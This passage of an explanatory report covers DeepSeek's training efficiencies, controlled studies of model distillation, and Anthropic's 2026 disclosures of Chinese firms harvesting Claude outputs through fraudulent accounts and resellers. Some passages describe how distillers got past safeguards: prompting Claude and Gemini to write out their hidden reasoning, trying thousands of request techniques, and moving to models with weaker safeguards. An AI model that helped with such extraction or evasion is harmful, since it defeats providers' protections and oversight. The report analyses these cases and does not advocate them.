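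With three correct attempts and one wrong one, each correct attempt would get an advantage of only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one. If the attempts are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method also limits how much a single update can change the model.

GRPO is cheaper than the usual method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO needs a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. In DeepSeek's test on a small programming model, PPO nearly matched GRPO on mathematics after careful tuning, so GRPO's advantage was mostly lower cost and convenience.

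Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. It took 512 chips a little over eight days. By the end, R1-Zero scored 77.9 percent on AIME, or 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from many attempts. Its accuracy on the hardest problems in another test, MATH, rose from about 55 to 90 percent.

The model's written reasoning also became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, and "wait" hardly appeared in the first 4,000 training steps. V3-Base had already been trained on worked solutions from the web, so reinforcement learning probably turned checking from a rare habit into a routine one.

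The method was harder to apply to tasks like writing, because no program can check whether an essay is good. For these tasks, DeepSeek used examples made by people and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. When it trained for longer against a grading model, the grader's scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming. Software engineering was also difficult, because each attempt took a long time to test. A stronger model's answers would have helped DeepSeek more in these areas than in mathematics. DeepSeek later used R1's answers to train several smaller models.

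### The comparison with o1

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as many. The estimate for R1 is more reliable because it is based on parameter and token counts that DeepSeek published. Epoch calls its number for o1 a "speculative guesstimate". OpenAI has not published the model's size or the amount of data it used, so Epoch assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later stages of training needed comparatively little computing power.

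R1's advantage would shrink to about threefold if o1 took a third of Epoch's figure, and would exceed tenfold if OpenAI used a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning. Timing probably explains part of the gap, because GPT-4o came out seven months before V3 and DeepSeek could draw on research published in the meantime. R1 likely took less computing power than o1, but "ten times less" is a guess. Epoch itself considers many of the claims about R1's low cost overstated.

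### DeepSeek's later models

After R1, DeepSeek concentrated on reducing the cost of processing long texts. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. This became a serious expense as developers turned to agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools and build up a long record as they go.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single change to the architecture, called sparse attention. A small component, the "lightning indexer", quickly scores earlier tokens for relevance, and the model then applies full attention only to the highest-scoring ones. DeepSeek added sparse attention by training an existing model further, which avoided the cost of training a new one from scratch.

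DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, in a large version called Pro and a small one called Flash. V4 has two kinds of attention layer. One merges every four tokens into one stored entry and then picks out the relevant entries. The other merges far more tokens into each entry but looks at all of them. For a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the arithmetic per new token and 10 percent of the attention memory that V3.2 needs, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the memory at roughly 2 percent of what a common older design would need.

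Other changes made training itself more efficient. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a method of adjusting the weights that helps the model learn faster and more stably than DeepSeek's previous method. A mathematical constraint on the connections between layers stops signals from growing out of control as they pass through the model. In the later stages of training, DeepSeek prepared the experts to run with 4-bit weights.

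| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a lookup memory | 8 billion when reading, 16 billion when writing | 45 trillion |

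The six-operations rule puts V4-Flash's pretraining at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter less than V3's. V4-Flash's base model still beat V3.2's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. V4-Pro needed about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3. DeepSeek used its efficiency gains both to train a model with less compute and to train a much bigger one.

V4 also shows how a company can distill from its own models. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in mathematics, programming and other fields, and then trained a single model to match their output probabilities. This is distillation in the original sense, which DeepSeek can do because it owns the specialist models and so has access to those probabilities.

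DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January.

V4.1-Flash followed in September. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it needs 890 bytes of attention memory per token, 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. A million tokens take up less than a gigabyte, compared with about 389 gigabytes under the first model's design. DeepSeek reports that the base model is about as good as V4-Pro's, with a third of the parameters. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports the company's claim that V4.1-Flash beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests. DeepSeek says it still trails the largest models on scientific tasks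 that demand expert knowledge. An October update made it faster and its answers shorter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

DeepSeek's engineers write that they improved the training stages after V4.1-Flash's pretraining by automatically generating far more data and practice tasks, without any new algorithm. This matters to the dispute over distillation because another company's outputs can help a developer make data and practice tasks, but not compress attention memory or schedule chips.

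### What weight security could not have prevented

DeepSeek could have made all of these savings even if American companies had guarded their weights perfectly from 2023 onwards. Many of the ideas came from published research. Google researchers had described large mixture-of-experts models years earlier, several groups had published work on 8-bit training, and Muon also came from outside DeepSeek. DeepSeek's engineers developed other ideas themselves, including multi-head latent attention, DualPipe and GRPO. They published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

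OpenAI's announcement of o1 probably helped DeepSeek by showing that such a model was possible and therefore worth trying to build. Epoch AI compares this effect to that of the first four-minute mile. DeepSeek released R1-Lite, a forerunner of R1, on November 20, 2024, about ten weeks after the announcement (DeepSeek, 2025). No security measure could have prevented the announcement from helping DeepSeek. OpenAI would have had to keep o1's existence secret, and then it could not have sold the model.

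DeepSeek needed Nvidia's chips, so export controls might have slowed it down. OpenAI might also have slowed it down by closing any accounts DeepSeek used to take answers from OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek's savings also spread to other developers because it published its methods and weights. Huan Sun told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 up to that point. One person at a frontier laboratory told the newsletter AI Proem that Moonshot and Z.ai had built Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 on DeepSeek's models. The newsletter did not verify this, and it notes that both companies also did substantial work of their own. Any developer who wants a strong base model can legally download one from DeepSeek for free, and so has less reason to steal one.

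DeepSeek may not always release the weights of its future models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports a new company policy, dated December, that covers risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under the policy, if a future model reaches the world frontier in one of these areas, DeepSeek will publish its weights only with documented evidence that it is safe enough.

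## What distillation transfers in controlled experiments

None of DeepSeek's savings in computing power required another company's answers. Outsiders can learn little from accusations about how much such answers add to a model's abilities, because they cannot see the model that the developer would have built without them. Researchers who run their own distillation experiments can train a model with such answers and one without, then compare the two. Most of these experiments use small students and teachers whose reasoning is visible, so they show what distillation can do in favourable conditions.

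### The original method

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress a large neural network, or a group of them, into a small one that would take less compute to run. They noticed that the probabilities a trained model assigns to wrong answers contain useful information. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. A small "student" model that learns these relative probabilities learns something about how the large "teacher" model generalizes.

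The same applies to words. Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the" and a language model must choose between "mat", "sofa" and "moon". It gives each word a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(word) = exp(z(word) ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(z ÷ T) over all the words

T is the "temperature", normally 1. At that temperature, scores of 6, 4 and 0 give probabilities of 87.9, 11.9 and 0.2 percent. At a temperature of 2, they become 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 percent. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature during training to make the small probabilities large enough to influence the student.

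The student produces its own probabilities, q, at the same temperature. The training software then adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

soft loss = −sum of p(word) × log q(word) over all the words

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the researchers also know the correct answer, they can add a "hard" loss, −log q(correct word), calculated at a temperature of 1:

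total loss = (1 − w) × T² × soft loss + w × hard loss

The best results came with a small weight, w, on the hard loss. Without the factor T², raising the temperature, T, would shrink the influence of the soft loss.

Two imaginary students show what the teacher's probabilities add, with the temperature at 1:

| | "mat" | "sofa" | "moon" | Loss using only the word "mat" | Loss using the teacher's probabilities |
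|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | | |
| Student A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Student B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

Student B rates "moon" above "sofa", which is a worse mistake than any that student A makes. A developer who knows only that the teacher wrote "mat" cannot tell the two students apart.

In one of the 2015 experiments, a large network made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digits and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network learned from the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognized 98.6 percent of the threes in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

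### Learning from text alone

An API customer receives only the word "mat". *SODA* (2026) describes this as the practical reality of distilling models such as GPT-5 or Claude. The usual approach is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text, which treats each word the teacher wrote as the correct answer, so the student trains only on the hard loss in the formula above.

This is a weaker form of distillation, but the text carries some information about the probabilities, because the teacher picks its words at random according to them. A customer who sent the same opening a thousand times would get "sofa" about 119 times and "moon" about twice. Repetition can roughly estimate the probabilities for a single word this way, but an answer thousands of words long has so many possible versions that no customer could collect more than a tiny fraction of them. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation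 for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats fine-tuning on a teacher's text as an approximate way of matching the teacher's distribution of whole answers.

In June 2026 people disagreed over whether distillation through an API was "impossible" because they defined distillation differently. The 2015 method requires the model's probabilities, so customers who can't see them can't use it. But customers can easily train a model on the answers, which is what the American companies complain about. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) had avoided the confusion by calling this second practice "model imitation".

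### From copying style to copying reasoning

Gudibande and colleagues tested a popular belief of early 2023 that anyone could cheaply reproduce ChatGPT by fine-tuning a small open model on its answers. They trained models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. The results looked excellent at first, with crowd workers rating about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

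Tests of knowledge and problem solving gave a different result. On factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 percent before the imitation training and 15 percent after it, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent. The model had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and frequent use of lists, but not its knowledge. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding ChatGPT conversations. Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. Training on 6,000 examples written in the style of the factual test raised the score to 27 percent.

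The researchers concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly trains it to use them. This still seems right for factual knowledge. But they trained their models mostly on finished answers, and the reasoning models that arrived in late 2024 could also provide whole reasoning traces. The open base models available as students had also improved a great deal by then.

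DeepSeek tested what traces could teach such models when it released R1. Its researchers fine-tuned several open models, including Alibaba's Qwen models, on about 800,000 examples that they had produced with R1. They used no reinforcement learning on these students. For comparison, they also took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in percent:

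| Model | How it learned to reason | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | R1's examples | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | R1's examples | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | R1's examples | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | R1's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| R1 (the teacher) | Mostly reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
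| GPT-4o | Not a reasoning model | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The largest student came within about seven points of R1 on AIME with a twentieth as many parameters. Even the smallest beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics. On GPQA, however, which is a four-choice test, the smallest student scored only about nine points above chance. A very small model can apparently learn a way of working more easily than it can absorb knowledge, which fits the 2023 findings.

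Distillation also clearly beat reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek had tried reinforcement learning on still smaller models early in the project, with little success, because they tended to repeat themselves as their attempts grew longer. But the comparison leaves out the work of training the teacher. DeepSeek had already carried out reinforcement learning on a much larger model to produce R1, and the students were trained on R1's traces. The researchers warn that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

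DeepSeek also had an ideal teacher in R1, its own model. It could see all of R1's reasoning and generate as many examples as it liked. A developer distilling a closed American model has to extract the hidden reasoning traces or work without them.

### The strongest model is often not the best teacher

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested whether the most capable model is the best teacher, as part of more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a set of reasoning examples. In each experiment, they changed one step of the process, produced 31,600 examples, and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them.

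One experiment compared R1 as a teacher with QwQ-32B, a smaller open-weight reasoning model from the Qwen team. R1 was the stronger model, scoring 23 points higher on a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, but QwQ-32B was the better teacher. The student trained on QwQ's answers to mathematics questions averaged 44.2 percent over eight tests, while the student trained on R1's answers to the same kind of questions averaged 41.6 percent. The result for programming questions was similar.

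*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) also found that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than the smaller QwQ-32B. R1 was a poor match for a 3-billion-parameter student, and teachers from unrelated model families often did badly. The likely reason is that a student has trouble learning from reasoning very unlike its own. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes checking the match directly by giving the student the first part of a correct solution and counting how often it can finish, but describes the choice of teacher as an open problem.

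How the examples were prepared also mattered. Guha and colleagues found that asking the teacher the same question 16 times was a good way to get more data, but none of their methods for removing wrong answers helped significantly. They then used the best version of each step to make 1.2 million examples with QwQ-32B. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3 percent over 12 tests, compared with 42.9 percent for the model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The larger number of examples presumably explains some of the difference, but using a weaker teacher than R1 evidently did little harm.

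The training also raised the share of harmful requests that the model fully complied with on one test, from 14.5 percent for the original Qwen model to 55.5 percent for OpenThinker3-7B. Guha and colleagues included no safety examples in the training data. In 2023, by contrast, students trained on ChatGPT's general conversations picked up some of its caution. A teacher's safeguards therefore pass to the student only if the training examples demonstrate them.

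*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows where distillation fits in the making of a complete model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built the model and published all of its training data and intermediate versions. The developers first included reasoning traces in midtraining, a short stage after the main pretraining that uses carefully chosen data. They then fine-tuned the model on more traces, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning. The model's performance improved at each stage after midtraining.

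After an extended round of reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 78.1 percent on AIME 2025. The Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 56.3 percent, though it did about four points better on GPQA. The two have different base models, so the AIME gap can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning, but the result suggests that a developer who stops at fine-tuning gives up a lot of mathematical ability.

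Training the original 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days, including 47 for the base model. Distillation mainly helps with the remaining nine. A developer can save the 47 days only by starting from somebody else's weights, and many open models' weights can be downloaded legally.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) that the OpenThoughts and Olmo projects have struggled to update their methods to use the strongest models as teachers. He suggests that open models may be easier to distill from because developers can modify and experiment with them. If so, losing access to American companies' APIs would set Chinese developers back less than one would expect from the gap between American and open models, at least in fields where open models are already good.

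### Why a student needs its own attempts

Another model's solutions are useful for fine-tuning but of little use for reinforcement learning, because the reinforcement learning calculation assumes that the model being trained (the student) wrote the attempts. Another model's solution contains many tokens that the student would almost never have chosen, so it is a poor guide to which of the student's own tendencies need to change. Researchers call such data "off-policy" and the student's own attempts "on-policy".

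A student model trained only on a teacher's good solutions also gets no practice at recovering from mistakes. If it makes an error in the third line of a solution, it is in a situation the teacher's examples never covered, and further errors tend to follow. Training it on its own attempts exposes it to these situations and rewards it for recovering.

On-policy distillation combines the two kinds of training. The student makes the attempts, and a teacher scores every token. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe a version with several teachers that the Chinese company Xiaomi used for its model MiMo-V2-Flash:

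1. The developer fine-tunes a base model on a wide range of examples.
2. It makes several copies and trains each by reinforcement learning in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. These specialists become the teachers.
3. The fine-tuned model from the first step becomes the student and attempts problems from all of the fields.
4. The specialist in the relevant field reads each attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token.
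5. The training software moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

The quantity to reduce at each token is the "reverse KL divergence", which measures how far the student's probabilities, q, are from the teacher's, p:

loss = sum of q(token) × log(q(token) ÷ p(token)) over all possible tokens

In the simplest version, each token the student generates gets a score of log p − log q, where p is the teacher's probability for that token and q is the student's. If q is 0.5 and p is 0.05, the score is log(0.05 ÷ 0.5) = −2.3, and the token becomes less likely. If p is 0.8 instead, the score is +0.47. An attempt 5,000 tokens long yields 5,000 scores, whereas each of R1-Zero's attempts got a single overall reward. The method also takes little compute, because the teacher only has to process the attempt, not generate any text.

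Ma and colleagues compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on text written by the same specialists. The table, calculated from the paper's scores, shows how much of the gap between the starting model and the specialists each method closed.

| Field | Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81% | 91% |
| Following instructions | 101% | 95% |
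| Software engineering | 65% | 95% |

Distilling from text alone was enough for following instructions and nearly enough for mathematics. It fell well short in software engineering, where an attempt can involve dozens of steps and early mistakes can accumulate. This matters for distillation through an API because software engineering is one of the abilities developers most want to copy.

An API customer can't use this method on a closed model. In *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), for example, the teachers split text into the same tokens as the student and return the probabilities of the 32 most likely tokens at every position. Even full access to an unrelated teacher may not be enough. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen model, the student's score on AIME 2025 fell from 51.5 to 45.6 percent, almost exactly its score before training. In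 another version of the method, training broke down completely and the score fell below 1 percent. The original specialist had worked well because it was a further-trained copy of the student's starting model, so the two models behaved similarly.

For an API customer, the closest substitute for stealing weights is probably the method that Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft developed in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025). They train a second model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and reward the student when its answers resemble the teacher's. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, when GPT-4o graded their chat answers. But Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that AI judges, like human ones, were easily swayed by style, so the result is weak evidence that the method can transfer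 difficult reasoning.

Several Chinese developers now distill from their own specialists in this way. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models that use the method, and *UI-MOPD* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers. The method has also spread beyond China, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into one 250-billion-parameter model. American companies could not interrupt this kind of distillation by closing accounts, because the developer owns all the models involved.

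### How much distillation still contributes

Lambert and Beren both argue that distilling American models matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning. Lambert says Chinese developers use distillation mainly to give their models initial reasoning ability, during midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, with data sets of around a million prompts. He doubts that they use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because that would be too expensive and models are unreliable graders. Distilled examples mattered more when developers did little reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning then accounted for most of the improvement over the base model, whereas now a long process of further training follows it.

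Beren, writing in June 2026, likewise attributes the big gains to reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. A model must be able to solve some of the problems before it can improve this way, and borrowed traces help it reach that point. A developer can also get there without them by having the model try each problem many times and fine-tuning it on the successes, though this uses more computing power. In his experience, the main obstacles are usually other tasks, such as building varied practice problems and scoring them reliably.

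Beren also points out that American companies pay human experts large sums to write out their reasoning, which he regards as distilling from people. He says Chinese companies prefer to distill from models because it is cheaper and easier, but could hire experts at home if they had to. On this view, unauthorized distillation saves developers money and time but gives them nothing they could not get another way.

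Lambert builds open models, and Beren says that his company, Zyphra, distills from other models too. Both therefore know the work at first hand, but they also have some interest in playing down the importance of distillation. Neither gives measurements from a large Chinese model. R1-Zero is good evidence for their claim that reinforcement learning can work without borrowed traces. But DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model shows that reinforcement learning can give a much worse result than distillation when the model is small.

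The main exception, according to Lambert, is when a developer moves into a new domain, where he expects distillation to be very useful. He gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A model trained with the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so it makes almost no progress in a field where it fails at nearly everything. Fine-tuning it on a frontier model's solutions could raise its success rate from nearly zero to a few percent, after which it can learn from its own attempts.

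Such a start might save a developer months of work. That is a substantial advantage when Chinese models lag American ones by only a few months, even if distillation accounts for only a small part of the finished model's ability. It is also the advantage a company could most easily deny a rival, because a new field may have no good open-weight teacher. However, the developer would need access to the frontier model's reasoning. Lambert says that developers obtain it by getting around the intended behaviour of the API, and that examples without it would be very hard to train on.

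### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues thought that a model trained by imitation could at best roughly match its target. Later experiments have found exceptions, mostly on narrow tasks. In one, Guha and colleagues had R1 classify 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. R1 answered five times for each opinion, and the researchers kept only the traces whose answer matched the majority. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these traces was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 73.9 percent for R1 and 27.1 percent for the Qwen model before this training.

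The student could outperform R1 because the vote had removed many of R1's occasional mistakes from the examples. Specializing in a single task presumably helped too. Across a broad range of 12 tests, the same research group's OpenThinker3-7B averaged 55.3 percent, compared with 64.2 percent for its teacher, QwQ-32B, and scored higher than QwQ-32B on only one.

A student with several specialist teachers can slightly outperform them on some tasks. MiMo-V2-Flash scored 84.4 percent on a university-run mathematics competition, compared with 82.6 percent for its best teacher. It was a little worse than its teachers at following instructions and software engineering. Ma and colleagues also repeated the process on their smaller model. They trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from the first student, and these were better than the original specialists. The second student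 was also better than the first.

In that experiment, reinforcement learning produced the new ability and distillation passed it on. Likewise, a developer that only imitates an American model's answers will generally remain below that model, as Amodei's account of distillation implies. It can surpass the American model by continuing with reinforcement learning on its own attempts, but this requires large amounts of computing power, which the American model's answers can't supply.

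## The campaigns against Claude that Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic published the first substantial figures on how much Chinese developers take from an American model, with counts released in February, June and September 2026. OpenAI's letter about DeepSeek had described methods more than amounts. In all, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of covertly collecting answers from Claude, its family of models, to train their own.

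Eleven days before Anthropic's first disclosure, Google reported a smaller case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). A campaign of more than 100,000 prompts had tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that ability in languages other than English. Google said its systems spotted the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It blamed such attempts on private companies and researchers around the world and did not single out China. It also said that people who wanted a technology company's secrets used to break into its computers, and that this is "no longer required" for many AI services. That is close to the substitution claim, but Google was writing only about copying "select" abilities.

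### The three disclosures

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 23, 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each presumably one request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It linked DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

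Anthropic made the second accusation in a June 10 letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. The letter said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic called the campaign "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" (Quartz, 2026).

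The third and longest account is part of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10.

| Disclosed | Developer | Exchanges | Period | Accounts | What the developer sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not given | Not given | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive answers on censored subjects |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not given | Hundreds | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
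| February | MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | Not given | Coding and tool use by agents |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5 | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, reasoning by agents, long tasks |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 on the busiest day | Reasoning traces, software engineering, low-level chip code, long tasks |
| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one network | Reasoning traces |
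| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given | Reasoning traces |
| September | Z.ai (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one operation | Reasoning traces, grading, cybersecurity |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Coding examples, grading |

Anthropic also named SenseTime and MiniMax in September but gave no counts for them.

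Anthropic itself reported the figure of 151 million exchanges for Alibaba that the press repeated. It covers everything Anthropic attributed to Alibaba from May to July, so it overlaps with the June figure of 28.8 million, and adding the two would count some exchanges twice. The June figure averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if all 28.8 million took place in May and early June, at least 122 million would remain for the next eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its use of Claude around the time Anthropic accused it, or Anthropic later found traffic that it had missed in June. If Anthropic did miss traffic, its early counts can be far too low.

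### False accounts and resellers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the developers went through resellers, often called transfer stations. According to Anthropic, the resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and also use access keys stolen from real customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

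When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another pool. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that competing developers buy from the same resellers.

Most of a reseller's customers just want to use Claude, but the reseller can save their conversations and sell them to a developer as training data. An article in Lawfare calls this "a happy by-product" of the trade. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such conversations and that MiniMax set up its own reselling business behind a shell company. The business offers only Anthropic and OpenAI models, not MiniMax's own. A developer that buys saved conversations doesn't have to send Claude any requests, so Anthropic's counts can miss it entirely.

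### What the developers did with Claude

Claude's reasoning traces were probably the most valuable thing they took. Like OpenAI, Anthropic hides or summarizes its models' traces, but it says Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all found ways to make Claude write them out. One developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. If this account is right, hiding the traces was a much weaker defence by mid-2026 than in 2024, when it would have been a serious obstacle to anyone distilling o1. Anthropic has since strengthened this defence, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports the company's estimate that distillers now get 90 to 99 percent less data.

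A distiller also needs good questions. Teaching a model to repair software, for example, takes thousands of realistic programming tasks, which are hard to invent. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek used their own customers' requests, secretly passing some of them to Claude. The customers received Claude's answers believing that they came from Kimi, Moonshot's model, or from DeepSeek's. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the answers for training. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, saved the sessions and later ran them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to collect more sessions.

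Other uses produced little text for a model to imitate. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, for use in reinforcement learning. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba had Claude help build practice tasks for reinforcement learning and research new model designs, which is engineering work that American software companies also pay for.

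Account records normally can't show whether anyone trained a model on Claude's answers, but they can when the company also uses Claude as an engineer. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor the training runs, so the records would cover the training itself. Anthropic may have learned in the same way that Alibaba put Claude's reasoning into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't say how it knows.

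All of these campaigns targeted publicly available models, mostly the Opus series. Z.ai tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Fable, the most capable public Claude model, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the public. In its June letter, Anthropic said distillation would help China reach the level of Mythos Preview sooner, but any such help would have had to come from the answers of less capable models.

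### How much text the exchanges contain

Nathan Lambert estimated the volume in Interconnects soon after the February disclosure. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is plausible for an agent working through a programming job. Moonshot and MiniMax together had 16.4 million exchanges:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

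Lambert rounded this to between 150 and 400 billion. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens. He thought it would be reasonable to make such a set ten times larger, so the two companies had collected enough to improve their models meaningfully. The same calculation for the other counts gives:

| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens, in billions | Compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning set |
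|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as reported in February | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 | 8 to 19 percent |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, as reported in February | 16.4 million | 164 to 410 | 8 to 21 times |
| DeepSeek, two weeks in July | 12.1 million | 121 to 303 | 6 to 15 times |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1,510 to 3,775 | 76 to 189 times |

Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were barely enough for a substantial experiment, and were probably the work of a small team that few others in the company knew about. He expected them to have a negligible effect on V4, DeepSeek's next large model. That seems right if they were used for general fine-tuning. A small set can still matter for a narrow purpose. DeepSeek started R1's training with only a few thousand traces, for example, but it could produce that many itself.

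By July, the same company was collecting about 80 times as much in two weeks. Those exchanges came too late for V4, which DeepSeek had previewed in April, but they might have contributed to V4.1-Flash, released in September. Its engineers attributed the model's better results after pretraining to large amounts of automatically generated data, though there is no public evidence that Claude wrote any of it.

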